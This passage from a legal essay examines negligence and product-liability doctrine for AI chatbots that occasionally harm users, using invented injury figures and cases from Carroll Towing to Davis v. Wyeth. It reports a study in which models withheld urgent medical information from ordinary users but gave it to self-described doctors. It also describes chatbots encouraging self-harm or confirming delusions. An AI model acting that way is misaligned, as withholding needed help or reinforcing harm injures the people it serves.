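A developer can use its measured failure rate to make its model safer, but a plaintiff can use the same measurement to show that the developer knew of the danger. Deployment simulation could increase this legal risk because it can produce a forecast of the harm, dated before release. If the developer then rejects a safeguard as too expensive, its records may look to a jury like the Ford Pinto memo as it is popularly remembered.

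Viscusi believes this problem has already led to deaths. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position and cut the power to the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. Viscusi blames the courts' hostility towards risk analyses for the company's failure to think systematically about safety. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, the journal version of the argument, says only that the earlier punitive awards may have caused that failure. This explanation is plausible, but poor management could also have caused it.

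Tort law discourages ignorance in several ways. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries, and test its products as thoroughly as their dangers require. A developer that ran no tests on suicidal conversations couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know how its model would respond.

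The duty to test reduces the legal advantage of not knowing about a danger, but doesn't remove it. The duty is less effective for very rare failures, which even reasonable testing can miss. Also, a company that should have known of a danger but didn't will often be only negligent, which leads to compensation but not usually to punitive damages.

Wilful blindness covers some of the remaining cases. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. If a civil court applied this test, a developer that cancelled a study after alarming early results would be wilfully blind, but one that never started a study and had no particular suspicion probably would not be. Helmreich and Pritchard would go further, since they say that deliberately ignoring how one's conduct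 may harm others is not due care, whatever the person believes.

Chatbot developers also have less to gain from ignorance than car makers do, because they often keep the conversations. After an injury, a plaintiff's expert could run an automatic grader on a sample of them and estimate the failure rate that the developer chose not to measure. Courts can order developers to hand over conversations, as a judge did in November 2025 when she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and others. The estimate would miss deleted conversations, and it would show only what the developer could have known, not that anyone there knew it.

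Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies' product risk analyses, with the value of a statistical life as the reference point for responsible decisions. This protection would be risky for AI if it covered every release that passed the company's own analysis. The number of injuries per failure is so uncertain that a developer could make almost any safeguard look too expensive by choosing a low estimate.

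A narrower rule would stop juries from treating the analysis as misconduct but let them punish what the company decided to do. Viscusi argued in earlier work that liability should depend on the company's decisions about risk and cost, not on whether it did the analysis. The jury would still see the failure rate, the available safeguards and the reasons for rejecting them. A developer that found a serious danger and ignored an inexpensive fix could still face punitive damages.

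## How low must a risk be before the care taken counts as reasonable?

No court has set a level of risk below which the care taken counts as reasonable. A developer that expects its model to injure some users is negligent only if it left out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. American lawyers usually describe this comparison with the Hand formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a sunken barge.

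On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and soon afterwards six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and had no good excuse for being away.

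In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had taken reasonable care. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the seriousness of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

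Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant sometimes had to go ashore. He held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

In the Hand formula, as Simons explains in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs* (2008), *B* is the extra cost of a particular precaution, including any benefits lost by taking it, and *PL* is the extra harm the precaution would prevent. The formula therefore can't show whether a failure rate is acceptable without a specific precaution to consider. Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of a million, one failure in 10,000 causes an injury, and each injury counts as a loss of $10 million (roughly the value US agencies put on a life).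 The expected loss is a tenth of a cent per conversation. Under the formula, leaving out a safeguard that would prevent all these failures would be negligent if it cost a twentieth of a cent per conversation, but not if it cost a whole cent.

### Can a risk be too small to matter?

English judges have come closer to saying that people may ignore some risks altogether. In August 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground near Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house almost 100 yards away. The top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch, and two club members with more than 30 years' experience had never seen such a hit there. According to the evidence described in the House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), batsmen had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years.

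Stone lost, although the club could foresee that a ball might eventually hit someone. Lord Reid agreed that she would have won if foreseeability were enough. But he thought a reasonable person could disregard a risk that was "extremely small", as quoted in the High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020). He also thought the case was close to the borderline.

Lord Reid added that courts should not consider how difficult the precautions would have been. This suggests a fixed threshold of risk, below which a defendant may do nothing and above which it must act however difficult the precautions are. But he later took a different view, as Dias points out in *Trouble on Oiled Waters* (1967).

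The later case, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), is usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. It concerned the same fire in Sydney as the earlier *Wagon Mound* case, but this time the owners of two damaged ships sued. Different evidence showed that a ship's engineer would have known the oil might catch fire, though only in very unusual circumstances. Lord Reid held the *Wagon Mound*'s operator liable. He wrote that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The operator had no such reason, because spilling the oil was illegal and wasted money.

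Two judges took a similar view in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), in which a child was injured by an abandoned boat that a council had failed to remove. According to the Law Gazette, they said that "reasonably foreseeable" was not a fixed point on the scale of probability, and that a court must also ask whether avoiding the risk would have cost too much. If a developer could eliminate a one-in-a-million failure by changing a setting, with no side effects, it would have no excuse under these cases for not doing so.

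They don't settle whether "extremely small" describes the risk to each person or to everyone together. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users and 94 injuries a year, the average user's annual risk is about one in 13 million, but someone is injured about every four days. Lord Reid thought it mattered whether the road beside a cricket ground was a busy street or a quiet country lane. This implies that a court should count everyone exposed to the danger and treat a chatbot with a billion users like a very busy street.

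*Miller v Jackson* (1977), which the High Court also discusses, is another warning for developers. Balls from a cricket ground had repeatedly landed on neighbouring houses and gardens. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane stressed "the certainty that they are going to happen again", and thought the club was negligent every time a ball came over and did damage. A developer could argue that those balls endangered the same few households, while its own failures affect different people, but that argument is weaker when a suicidal user talks to the chatbot every night.

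A large number of harmless uses can also help a defendant. In 2014 a cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park in London, and a trial judge held that the council should have put up warning signs. The High Court reversed the decision, mainly because anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket. It also criticised the trial judge for ignoring the council's evidence about risk. People had played on that pitch since at least 1897, the park had at least 10 million visits a year, and an official who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury in the borough. An AI developer could point to its billions of harmless conversations in the same way, although users can't see a dangerous reply coming as easily as walkers can see a cricket match.

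### What a billion users change

The effect of scale on the Hand formula depends on whether the cost of a precaution grows with use. Suppose the developer in the example can prevent 65% of the 94 injuries, or about 61 a year. At $10 million per injury, preventing them is worth about $610 million a year, or 51 cents per user.

A developer might do this by having another model check every conversation, at a cost of 30 cents per user per year, or by retraining the model once for $50 million. The table shows both costs for chatbots of different sizes, assuming that each precaution would prevent 65% of the injuries and that the retrained model stays in use for a year.

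| Weekly users | Injuries prevented a year | Value of preventing them | Cost of checking | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 0.6 | $6.1 million | $3.6 million | $50 million |
| 120 million | 6.1 | $61 million | $36 million | $50 million |
| 1.2 billion | 61 | $610 million | $360 million | $50 million |

Checking is worth its cost for all three chatbots, because the number of conversations to check and the number of injuries both grow in proportion to the number of users. If checking cost 60 cents per user instead, it wouldn't be worth it for any of them.

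Retraining costs the same however many users a chatbot has, so the cost per user is more than $4 for the smallest chatbot and about four cents for the largest. Under the Hand formula, retraining becomes necessary at about 98 million users. If the developer replaced the model after three months, retraining would prevent only a quarter as many injuries, and the threshold would rise to about 390 million users. A large developer may therefore have to take precautions that would be unreasonable for a small one with the same failure rate.

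Scale can also change which precaution a developer should choose. Retraining the largest chatbot's model would leave about 33 injuries a year. Also checking every conversation might prevent 65% of those, or about 21, and avoid about $210 million in harm, but it would still cost $360 million. The largest developer should therefore only retrain its model, while the smallest should only check conversations.

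A developer can also concentrate on the most dangerous conversations, much as Hand required an attendant during the working day but not necessarily at night. In the example, 1.8 million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A precaution that protected only them and still prevented 61 injuries a year would be worth up to about $6.50 per person per week. That would pay for quite an expensive model to read their conversations, though finding those people would also cost money.

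These results are much less certain than they look, because the number of injuries per failure could be a hundred times higher or lower than the invented figure. Preventing 65% of those injuries could therefore be worth anything from $6 million to $61 billion a year. Retraining would not be worth its cost at the low end but would clearly be necessary at the high end. Juries don't normally do this calculation, and usually decide what was reasonable after hearing about the danger and the available safeguards. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter, such as whether a safeguard has to be paid for once or in every conversation.

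### False alarms and withheld help

A safeguard also inconveniences users who didn't need it. Suppose the checking system wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages and interrupts the conversation each time. With 3 billion messages a day, that is about 1.1 billion unnecessary interruptions a year. Checking costs $360 million and prevents $610 million of harm, a net benefit of $250 million before counting the interruptions. If each interruption costs the user more than about 23 cents, the system does more harm than good. Somebody who values an hour at $14 would lose that much in about one minute.

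A system with a tenth as many false alarms would be worthwhile even if each false alarm cost the user $2. Reducing false alarms can therefore matter as much as catching more failures. English courts can also take the drawbacks of a precaution into account. Under section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, they may consider whether requiring it would prevent a "desirable activity" or discourage people from carrying it out.

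An AI system can also injure people by being too cautious. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras imagines a woman who tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens can strain the eyes, but it would tell a doctor who described the same symptoms that they might indicate a pituitary tumour and call for an urgent scan. Gringras tested six leading models and found that they gave critical information to people who presented themselves as doctors but withheld it from ordinary users.

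Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who chooses to help another person can be liable for doing so carelessly if this increases the danger or the person relies on the help. Gringras argues that a falsely reassuring answer meets this test because it makes the user less likely to see a doctor. The argument is strongest when a user describes symptoms and gets a personal assessment. It is weaker when the chatbot clearly refuses to answer, because a worried user still has a reason to look for help elsewhere. The experiment measured what models wrote, not whether anyone was harmed.

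Even so, a small harmful effect could cancel out a safeguard's benefits. Gringras says that people ask ChatGPT 40 million health questions a day, or at least that 40 million people ask it such questions daily, which comes to more than 14 billion questions a year. If stricter training caused one extra injury for every 240 million questions, it would cause about 61 injuries a year, as many as it prevented in the example.

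### Can lives saved make up for lives lost?

A court deciding what was reasonable can consider the injuries a safeguard would cause as well as those it would prevent. A developer that rejected stricter training because it would cause more deaths than it prevented would have a good defence to a claim that it should have adopted that training.

The lives a system saves can justify leaving out a safeguard only if adding it would mean saving fewer people. Suppose the chatbot persuades 500 people a year to get help that saves their lives. This is a strong reason not to withdraw it, but no reason to skip retraining that would prevent 61 injuries and still save the 500. Similarly, a surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients can still be negligent for leaving a sponge inside the next one. But if the retraining made the model so cautious that it saved only 430 people, the developer would have a reason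 to reject the retraining.

How the benefit comes about may also matter. In *Negligence*, Simons compares two drivers who speed through a town. Amy is taking her sick child to hospital. Beatrice is going to a business meeting, and missing it would delay a new health system, which might lead to several deaths. Most people would excuse Amy but not Beatrice, even though Beatrice's journey might save more lives. A developer that defends a dangerous model because it will speed up medical research is in a position like Beatrice's.

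Courts consider both the risks that conduct increases and the risks it reduces when they decide whether it was careless, but they usually ignore the reduced risks when they calculate damages. Suppose a developer carelessly chooses a model that will injure 100 people when another would have injured 80 different people. The choice adds only 20 injuries, but the developer could owe damages to all 100 people. The law professor Ariel Porat thinks courts should count the reduced risks in damages too, so the developer would pay a fifth of that amount.

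Porat's proposal would make total damages match the extra danger, but it would compensate each victim for only a fifth of the cost of the injury because strangers were safer. Porat raised the same problem, among others, in a later article. Coleman's reply, *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, argues that none of Porat's examples is a problem once tort law is understood on its own terms. Coleman has the better argument if damages are meant to repair a wrong to a particular person, but Porat does if they are meant only to give companies the right incentives.

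### Following the rest of the industry

In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had already rejected one argument a developer might use to avoid these calculations, that it took the same precautions as everyone else. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when they ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Weather forecasts broadcast the day before the gale would have persuaded careful captains to take shelter, as four other tows did. But neither tug had a working radio receiver, and only one towing company routinely supplied them.

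The tugs' owner was still liable, because radios were cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection for barges that were hard to manoeuvre. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If one AI company runs affordable tests of how its models respond to suicidal users in long conversations, other companies will find it hard to argue that such tests are unnecessary.

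Custom usually protects doctors and lawyers more than it protects other defendants. They are negligent only if they depart from accepted practice in their profession, and a respectable minority practice counts as accepted. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI developers better while their methods are changing quickly, though it would still make them liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

Custom is harder to rely on for AI because the field has only a few leading developers. Medical custom comes from many thousands of doctors with different employers. Three or four AI companies could create a custom by making similar commercial choices, and all of them might leave out the same expensive safeguard. Custom also concerns precautions more than results. A failure rate of one in a million could be customary because nobody has tried to lower it, even if a lower rate is possible.

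### A careful human or the safest rival

Another approach is to compare the model with a competent person doing the same job. A human adviser almost certainly makes a serious mistake more often than once in a million conversations, so this comparison would usually favour a model that makes one no more often than that. The comparison is most convincing when the user would otherwise have asked a person of similar skill. For example, a user loses a trained counsellor's help if they would otherwise have called a crisis line, but not if they would have talked to nobody.

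A developer hasn't necessarily taken reasonable care just because its model fails less often than a person would. Suppose a model failed once in a million conversations, and its developer could reduce this to once in ten million at almost no cost. Under both the Hand formula and *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the developer would have to make the improvement, even if the model already failed less often than a person would.

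A plaintiff would prefer to compare the model with the safest rival. If a rival failed only once in ten million conversations, a failure rate of one in a million would look ten times too high. But the rival might be safer only because it refuses to discuss difficult subjects, and a full count of its failures could include many people it didn't help. If every developer had to match the safest model, only one developer at a time could be confident that it had taken enough care.

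The law doesn't usually require a product to be as safe as possible. Simons gives the example of a tiny city car, which some people want because it is easy to park, even though its occupants are more likely to be hurt in a collision. Selling it seems acceptable even though safer cars exist. But chatbot users can't see a model's failure rate the way car buyers can see that a car is small.

A safer rival is better evidence that a particular precaution was available, like the radios on other tugs. Sometimes the developer's own product provides that evidence. Gringras argues that a model's fuller answers to doctors show that its developer could have given ordinary users better answers too. The developer could reply that ordinary users might misunderstand the same information, but it would then have to explain why adding context wouldn't prevent this.

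### Rights against convenience

All these comparisons allow some people's injuries to be weighed against benefits to others. To show why many people object, Simons uses an example that the law professor Gregory Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a television technician, and saving his life would mean interrupting a World Cup broadcast to a billion people for half an hour. If enough small disappointments could outweigh a death, it would be right to let him die. Most people think no number of disappointed viewers could justify letting him die.

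A chatbot developer could face a similar choice. Suppose the retraining that prevents 61 injuries also makes the chatbot's tone slightly less warm, and each of its 1.2 billion users would pay $1 a year to keep the old tone. Their loss would total $1.2 billion, almost twice the value of preventing the injuries. Under a simple version of the Hand formula, the developer could reasonably keep the old model. On a rights-based view, the pleasure of a warmer tone can't justify leaving vulnerable users in danger, however many people enjoy it.

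Taken to its limit, this view would prohibit too much. Simons points out that most people accept speed limits above 50 miles per hour, even though slower driving would save lives and the main benefit of speed is convenience. He rejects both simple cost-benefit analysis and views that forbid all trade-offs, and describes more moderate versions of each:

- A court could keep weighing total costs and benefits but also consider who bears the risk.
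- It could weigh a person's risks against the benefits to that same person, but not against small benefits to others.
- It could protect individuals from being sacrificed for others' benefit unless the benefit is extremely large.
- It could consider the risk to each individual and ignore the size of the population.

The average user of the chatbot in the example faces an annual risk of one in 13 million, which is easy to justify by the benefits of using it. Someone in the at-risk group faces a risk of one in a million every week, or about one in 19,000 over a year if they remain at risk. The developer would have to justify that risk by what the chatbot does for that person, not by how much other people enjoy it.

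Ignoring population size also means that having fewer users doesn't justify taking less care. Simons imagines a bus driver, Louise, whose bus is full on Monday and has one passenger on Tuesday. The Hand formula suggests that she may drive faster on Tuesday because fewer people would be hurt in a crash. This seems wrong, because the lone passenger deserves as much care as anyone on the full bus. By the same reasoning, the 12 million users of the small chatbot in the table deserve the same protection as the 1.2 billion users of the large one, even though retraining would cost over $4 for each of them.

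That argument is persuasive when the precaution is about equally burdensome either way, as slowing down is for Louise, but less so if requiring a $50 million precaution would close the small chatbot and leave its users without the service. A middle position would be to give every user a minimum level of protection, whatever the chatbot's size, and to expect more from large developers when a fixed cost would protect many people.

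The formula can also treat users unequally if *L* means the damages a court would award, because these depend partly on lost earnings. Judge Richard Posner acknowledged that his economic approach to tort law implied that people should feel free to drive faster in poor neighbourhoods. A developer that followed this logic would protect users in wealthy countries first. Using the same value for every life avoids that result. Simons concludes that the Hand formula can include such adjustments because it leaves open which benefits count and how much weight they deserve.

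### Is a rare failure a lapse or part of a reasonable design?

Courts are less forgiving when a person forgets a precaution than when a company reasonably decides not to adopt one. A nurse who has to check patients' wristbands thousands of times a year will eventually miss one. Getting every check right might require so much double-checking that other patients would suffer. Yet if the missed check leads to the wrong patient receiving a drug, a court will probably find the nurse negligent. Grady (1994) calls this kind of lapse a "compliance error" in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*.

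Courts generally treat precautions that last differently from precautions that someone must repeat. A hospital decides once whether to buy a machine that scans wristbands, and a court can compare the machine's cost with the injuries it would prevent. Staff must then use the machine for every patient, and courts generally don't ask whether missing one scan in 10,000 is a reasonable average. Negligence therefore works rather like strict liability for people who must repeat a precaution many times.

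One justification is practical. A court can see that the nurse missed this check but usually has no reliable record of the nurse's thousands of other checks. If a good average were a defence, almost every careless person would claim to have one.

If courts treated a chatbot's bad reply as a compliance error, a failure rate of one in a million would be no defence. The plaintiff would argue that the model had to respond safely to every suicidal user and didn't do so this time. The developer would answer that it trained and tested the model carefully, and that even a reasonable design unavoidably produces a small number of bad replies.

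The developer has the better argument under negligence law as it stands. Negligence depends on what people did, and nobody at the company forgot anything when the model wrote that reply. The practical justification is also weaker for chatbots, because a developer can sample conversations and estimate how often the model fails. A court could therefore judge the failure rate directly, although it would need to check that the developer had measured it honestly.

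Developers' employees can still make compliance errors. Suppose a company's system checks conversations for signs of suicide risk. If the system runs properly but misses a user who shows those signs, the miss is part of the design's risk, and the jury should ask whether a better system was worth its cost. If an engineer forgets to restart the system after an update, or a reviewer skips an urgent alert, that is an ordinary human lapse, even if it happens only once in a million alerts. The company would probably be liable for the lapse, since Choi notes that employers share liability for their employees' negligence at work.

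This difference could reward companies for replacing people with models. Imagine a counselling service whose staff have 10 million conversations a year and make a careless, harmful mistake in one in 10,000. Each of those 1,000 mistakes could lead to a negligence claim if it injured someone. A model with half the failure rate would make 500 harmful mistakes, and perhaps none would count as negligence. The public would be safer, but people injured by the remaining mistakes could lose the right to compensation they would have had against a human counsellor's employer.

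## What have courts held about products that injure only a few users in a million?

Someone injured by a carefully built AI model may lose a negligence case but can still argue that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning. The closest precedents concern vaccines, cosmetics and drinks bottles that injured very few users. The courts in those cases did not settle on an acceptable rate of injury. They required a warning about a risk below one in a million, yet excused a perfume maker that had received about one complaint per 11,000 sales.

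### Polio vaccine and the right to choose

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine containing live virus at a community clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months before he was vaccinated, the US Surgeon General had announced that the vaccine caused fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. The maker, Wyeth, had put extracts from the Surgeon General's report in a leaflet with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist who gave Davis the vaccine hadn't read it. The clinic's posters promoted vaccination without mentioning any risk.

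In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million from its vaccine was not unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit rejected this "purely statistical" approach. It accepted that the vaccine was worth selling despite its danger, but held that a maker must warn people when the harm is likely and grave enough, taken together, to call for a real choice. The court found that the risk of paralysis met this standard.

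The court thought Davis had a real choice because the risk of catching polio naturally was about as small as the vaccine's risk. The Surgeon General had predicted 0.9 cases per million people over 20 in 1962. Friedman criticises this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, and it does look wrong, because the prediction covered one year, while a vaccine protects for many, and it averaged in adults who were already immune. Davis might well have taken the vaccine if he had known the facts, but the court thought the decision was his to make. It ordered a new trial, where the jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused his polio.

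Six years later, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, required a warning about an even smaller risk. A young girl had developed polio after a nurse at a Texas health clinic gave her the same kind of vaccine. Bexis (2020), writing for lawyers who defend drug companies, quotes the court as calling the danger "qualitatively devastating" but "statistically miniscule". *Vaccines and Product Liability*, by the law professor Kitch, reprints a 1974 leaflet for a competing brand that reported about 30 cases from 147 million doses, or one in 4.9 million.

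According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), Wyeth had no role in the Texas programme and had enclosed a warning with the polio vaccine. The court still held Wyeth liable because it knew that clinics often gave the vaccine without individual medical advice. The court also presumed that the girl's parents would have acted on a warning unless Wyeth proved otherwise. Critics found this presumption unrealistic, since polio was spreading in the area and no US company was making the alternative killed-virus vaccine. In a similar case, the Oklahoma Supreme Court instead made the plaintiff prove that he would have refused the vaccine if warned. Congress later moved most vaccine claims into a compensation scheme.

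### Deodorant, perfume and hair lotion

Florence Wright had used Arrid deodorant for about five years when it gave her a rash in 1951. Some months later she tried it again and developed severe dermatitis, which tended to return unless she kept treating it. Over four years the maker had received 373 complaints of skin irritation and sold more than 82 million jars, or about one complaint per 220,000 jars. The trial judge thought so few complaints created no duty to warn.

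In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), the Second Circuit disagreed with the trial judge and held that the number of people injured does not always decide by itself whether a maker must warn. The court did not find the company liable, but told the trial judge to consider how serious the injury could be, how hard it would be to print a warning, and what an expert manufacturer should have known. In the court's view, the company did not have to change a formula that was safe for nearly everyone. But the company, which had advertised Arrid as "harmless", might have to warn the few people it knew could not use the product safely.

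Other courts have been much less sympathetic to people with unusual allergies. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Products Corp* (1964), a woman had reacted to the same ingredient, aluminium sulphate, in another deodorant. About one customer in 150,000 had complained. The New York Appellate Division held that the maker of a useful and reasonably safe product has no duty to warn a "microscopic fraction" of users about an unusual allergy. It relied on that decision in *Hafner v. Guerlain, Inc* (1970), where it held that 25 complaints from 270,000 sales did not make a perfume unfit for use.

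The Tenth Circuit's *Merrill v. Beaute Vues Corporation* (1956) concerned a much graver injury. Nina Merrill's eyesight was permanently damaged after she used a home hair-waving lotion, and a jury awarded her $45,000. The trial judge overruled the jury, and the appeals court agreed with the judge. The industry had sold more than 500 million packages, and the evidence included only two other injuries of this kind. The maker learned of both only after Merrill sued.

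| Case | Product | Reported rate | Harm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hafner* | Perfume | 1 complaint per 10,800 sales | Discomfort | Not unfit for use |
| *Kaempfe* | Deodorant | 1 complaint per 150,000 customers | Rash that healed | No duty to warn of rare allergies |
| *Wright* | Deodorant | 1 complaint per 220,000 jars | Recurring dermatitis | Possible duty to warn |
| *Davis* | Polio vaccine | Under 1 case per million doses | Paralysis | Warning required |
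| *Reyes* | Polio vaccine | About 1 case per 4.9 million doses | Polio | Warning required |
| *Merrill* | Hair lotion | 3 cases in over 500 million packages | Damaged eyesight | No liability |

The reported rates are rough because most people who get a rash never report it to the manufacturer, but severity still explains these rulings much better than frequency does. The exception is *Merrill*, where the maker didn't know of the danger and had no way to tell customers who was at risk.

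The *Reyes* court explained the allergy cases differently, reasoning that an allergy threatens only a small group, whereas everyone who took the vaccine ran the same small risk. This is a poor reason to give allergic people less protection, because each faces a higher risk than the average customer and could avoid it by buying something else. The Ninth Circuit thought the duty to warn was clearest when the danger fell on an identifiable group. In a latex glove case, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2000) allowed an allergic user to recover if the product endangers a "not-insignificant percentage" of its users.

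The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* partly reconciles the two lines of cases. It requires a warning when a substantial number of people are allergic, but under its commentary that number can be smaller if the harm is more severe.

A chatbot creates both kinds of risk. It might give any user the wrong drug dose, much as the vaccine might have given anyone polio. Encouraging suicide endangers a minority of users, as an allergen in a product does. In the earlier invented example, someone who remained in the at-risk group all year faced hundreds of times the average user's risk. The harm is grave, the developer knows the group exists, and the group contained 1.8 million people in any given week. A court following *Kaempfe* would struggle to call that a microscopic fraction, so the developer would probably owe these users a warning under either line of cases.

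### Would "ChatGPT can make mistakes" be enough?

ChatGPT shows users a short notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The US government gave a similarly general warning on a form in its 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, telling people that "the possibility of severe or fatal reactions exists", as with any vaccine or drug, but that such reactions were rare. The Northern District of Iowa reprinted the form in *Brazzell v. United States* (1985).

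In *Petty v. United States* (1984), the Eighth Circuit held that the programme's warning was inadequate. According to Kitch, the judges objected that it did not specifically mention serum sickness, the illness Robert Petty developed. Kitch counters that no epidemiological evidence linked flu vaccine to serum sickness, and a dissenting judge feared that such a strict rule would make mass vaccination impossible. (Kitch discloses that his father and brother were partners in a law firm that defended a vaccine maker.) Iowa law, which governed the case, was also unusually harsh on vaccine makers. In the later appeal in *Brazzell v. United States*, the Eighth Circuit described its earlier prediction that Iowa would treat them as knowing every risk, even an unforeseeable one.

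Most courts would expect less from a developer, but the notice in ChatGPT is vaguer than the swine flu form because it doesn't mention injury. It may be enough for a wrong date, or even for a wrong dose that the user could easily check. It does little to help someone whose delusion the chatbot is confirming, because that person has no reason to think the reply is a mistake. A useful warning would name the danger, as the polio leaflet did. It might tell users that the chatbot has sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves, especially in long conversations.

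OpenAI has acknowledged in a company blog post that its safeguards can degrade in long exchanges, but many users will never read that post. A plaintiff's lawyer would compare it to Wyeth's leaflet, which showed that the company knew of the danger but never reached the man who took the vaccine.

Warnings also have limits. If a chatbot listed every way it might fail, hardly anyone would read the list, and a suicidal person may be unable to act on a warning mid-conversation. A parent might act on one, though, and some courts would presume so, as in *Reyes*. The Restatement's commentary says that a company should design a danger out of a product, where it reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning. Under that approach, a developer that could reasonably fix its model can't just add a notice instead.

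A disclaimer in the terms of service, by contrast, is meant to determine who pays for an injury. Software companies still use these disclaimers widely. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that makers of physical goods once used them too, until courts stopped enforcing them.

Developers also sell their models to other businesses, so it may be unclear who should warn the public. A drug company normally only has to warn the prescribing doctor, and a developer that supplies a hospital could argue that it only had to warn the hospital. Under *Davis*, that argument would fail if the developer knew that patients were using the model without seeing the warning. In *Mazur v. Merck* (1992), which Bexis describes, a vaccine maker won because its contract required the US Centers for Disease Control to make sure that patients received individual medical advice or a meaningful warning. A developer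 could put a similar term in its contracts, but this may not always work, because the court in *Petty* held that a maker remains responsible if the intermediary's warning is inadequate.

### Dangers discovered after release

When Wyeth first sold its vaccine in 1962, nobody knew that it could cause polio. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the company couldn't have warned anyone then, but held that the duty to warn began once experience revealed the danger. The court set no exact date, but said the duty had certainly begun by the time Davis took the vaccine, six months after the Surgeon General's announcement.

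Under Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller must warn people after a sale if it knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk and can identify and reach the people who need the warning. The duty applies only if those people are probably unaware of the risk and the risk is great enough to justify the effort of warning them.

These conditions are often hard to meet for old machinery, whose owners may have sold it several times. A chatbot developer can meet them easily, because it can show a message to every user who logs in. It also collects new evidence constantly, because a failure too rare to appear in testing may happen thousands of times on the first day of use.

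A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also replace it, which a vaccine maker can't do once people have swallowed the dose. Every new conversation is in effect a new supply of the product, so a court might treat continuing to run a model with a known flaw as further carelessness and not just a failure to warn. In the earlier example of a flawed update that added about 65 injuries in four weeks, about 16 more people would be injured in each week of delay. A company that lets people download its model may only be able to publish a warning and a corrected version, because copies on other people's computers keep the flaw.

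### Exploding bottles

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and severed nerves and muscles. A warning would not have helped her, and she couldn't say what the bottling company had done wrong. An engineer from the glass manufacturer testified that it tested about one bottle in 600 at more than nine times the normal pressure, and that the tests were almost infallible.

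In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court's majority upheld the jury's verdict for Escola by inferring that the bottler had been negligent. It reasoned that because the tests for defects were so reliable, a bottle would not ordinarily explode unless the bottler had overfilled it or failed to check it properly before reuse. A single harmful reply from a chatbot, however, is weak evidence of negligence, because even careful developers cannot prevent every such reply.

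Justice Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but thought the company should have to pay even if it had been careful. He pointed out that manufacturers can anticipate some dangers, insure against them and spread the cost over all their customers, while an injury can ruin the person who suffers it. He wrote that individual accidents might be rare and haphazard, but that the danger was "a constant risk and a general one". No other judge joined his opinion. The California court adopted his rule in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and it spread to most other states after the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* included it in 1965.

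The vaccine cases show the limit of this rule. In the 1950s Cutter Laboratories sold a killed-virus polio vaccine that contained some live virus and gave people polio, and a California court held the company liable. Wyeth's vaccine also gave people polio, but it was supposed to contain live virus. The Ninth Circuit found that the vaccine was "precisely what was intended", so Wyeth's liability depended on its failure to warn.

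### Infected blood and unreliable pacemakers

English and EU law don't formally divide defects into these categories. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 put into effect, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect.

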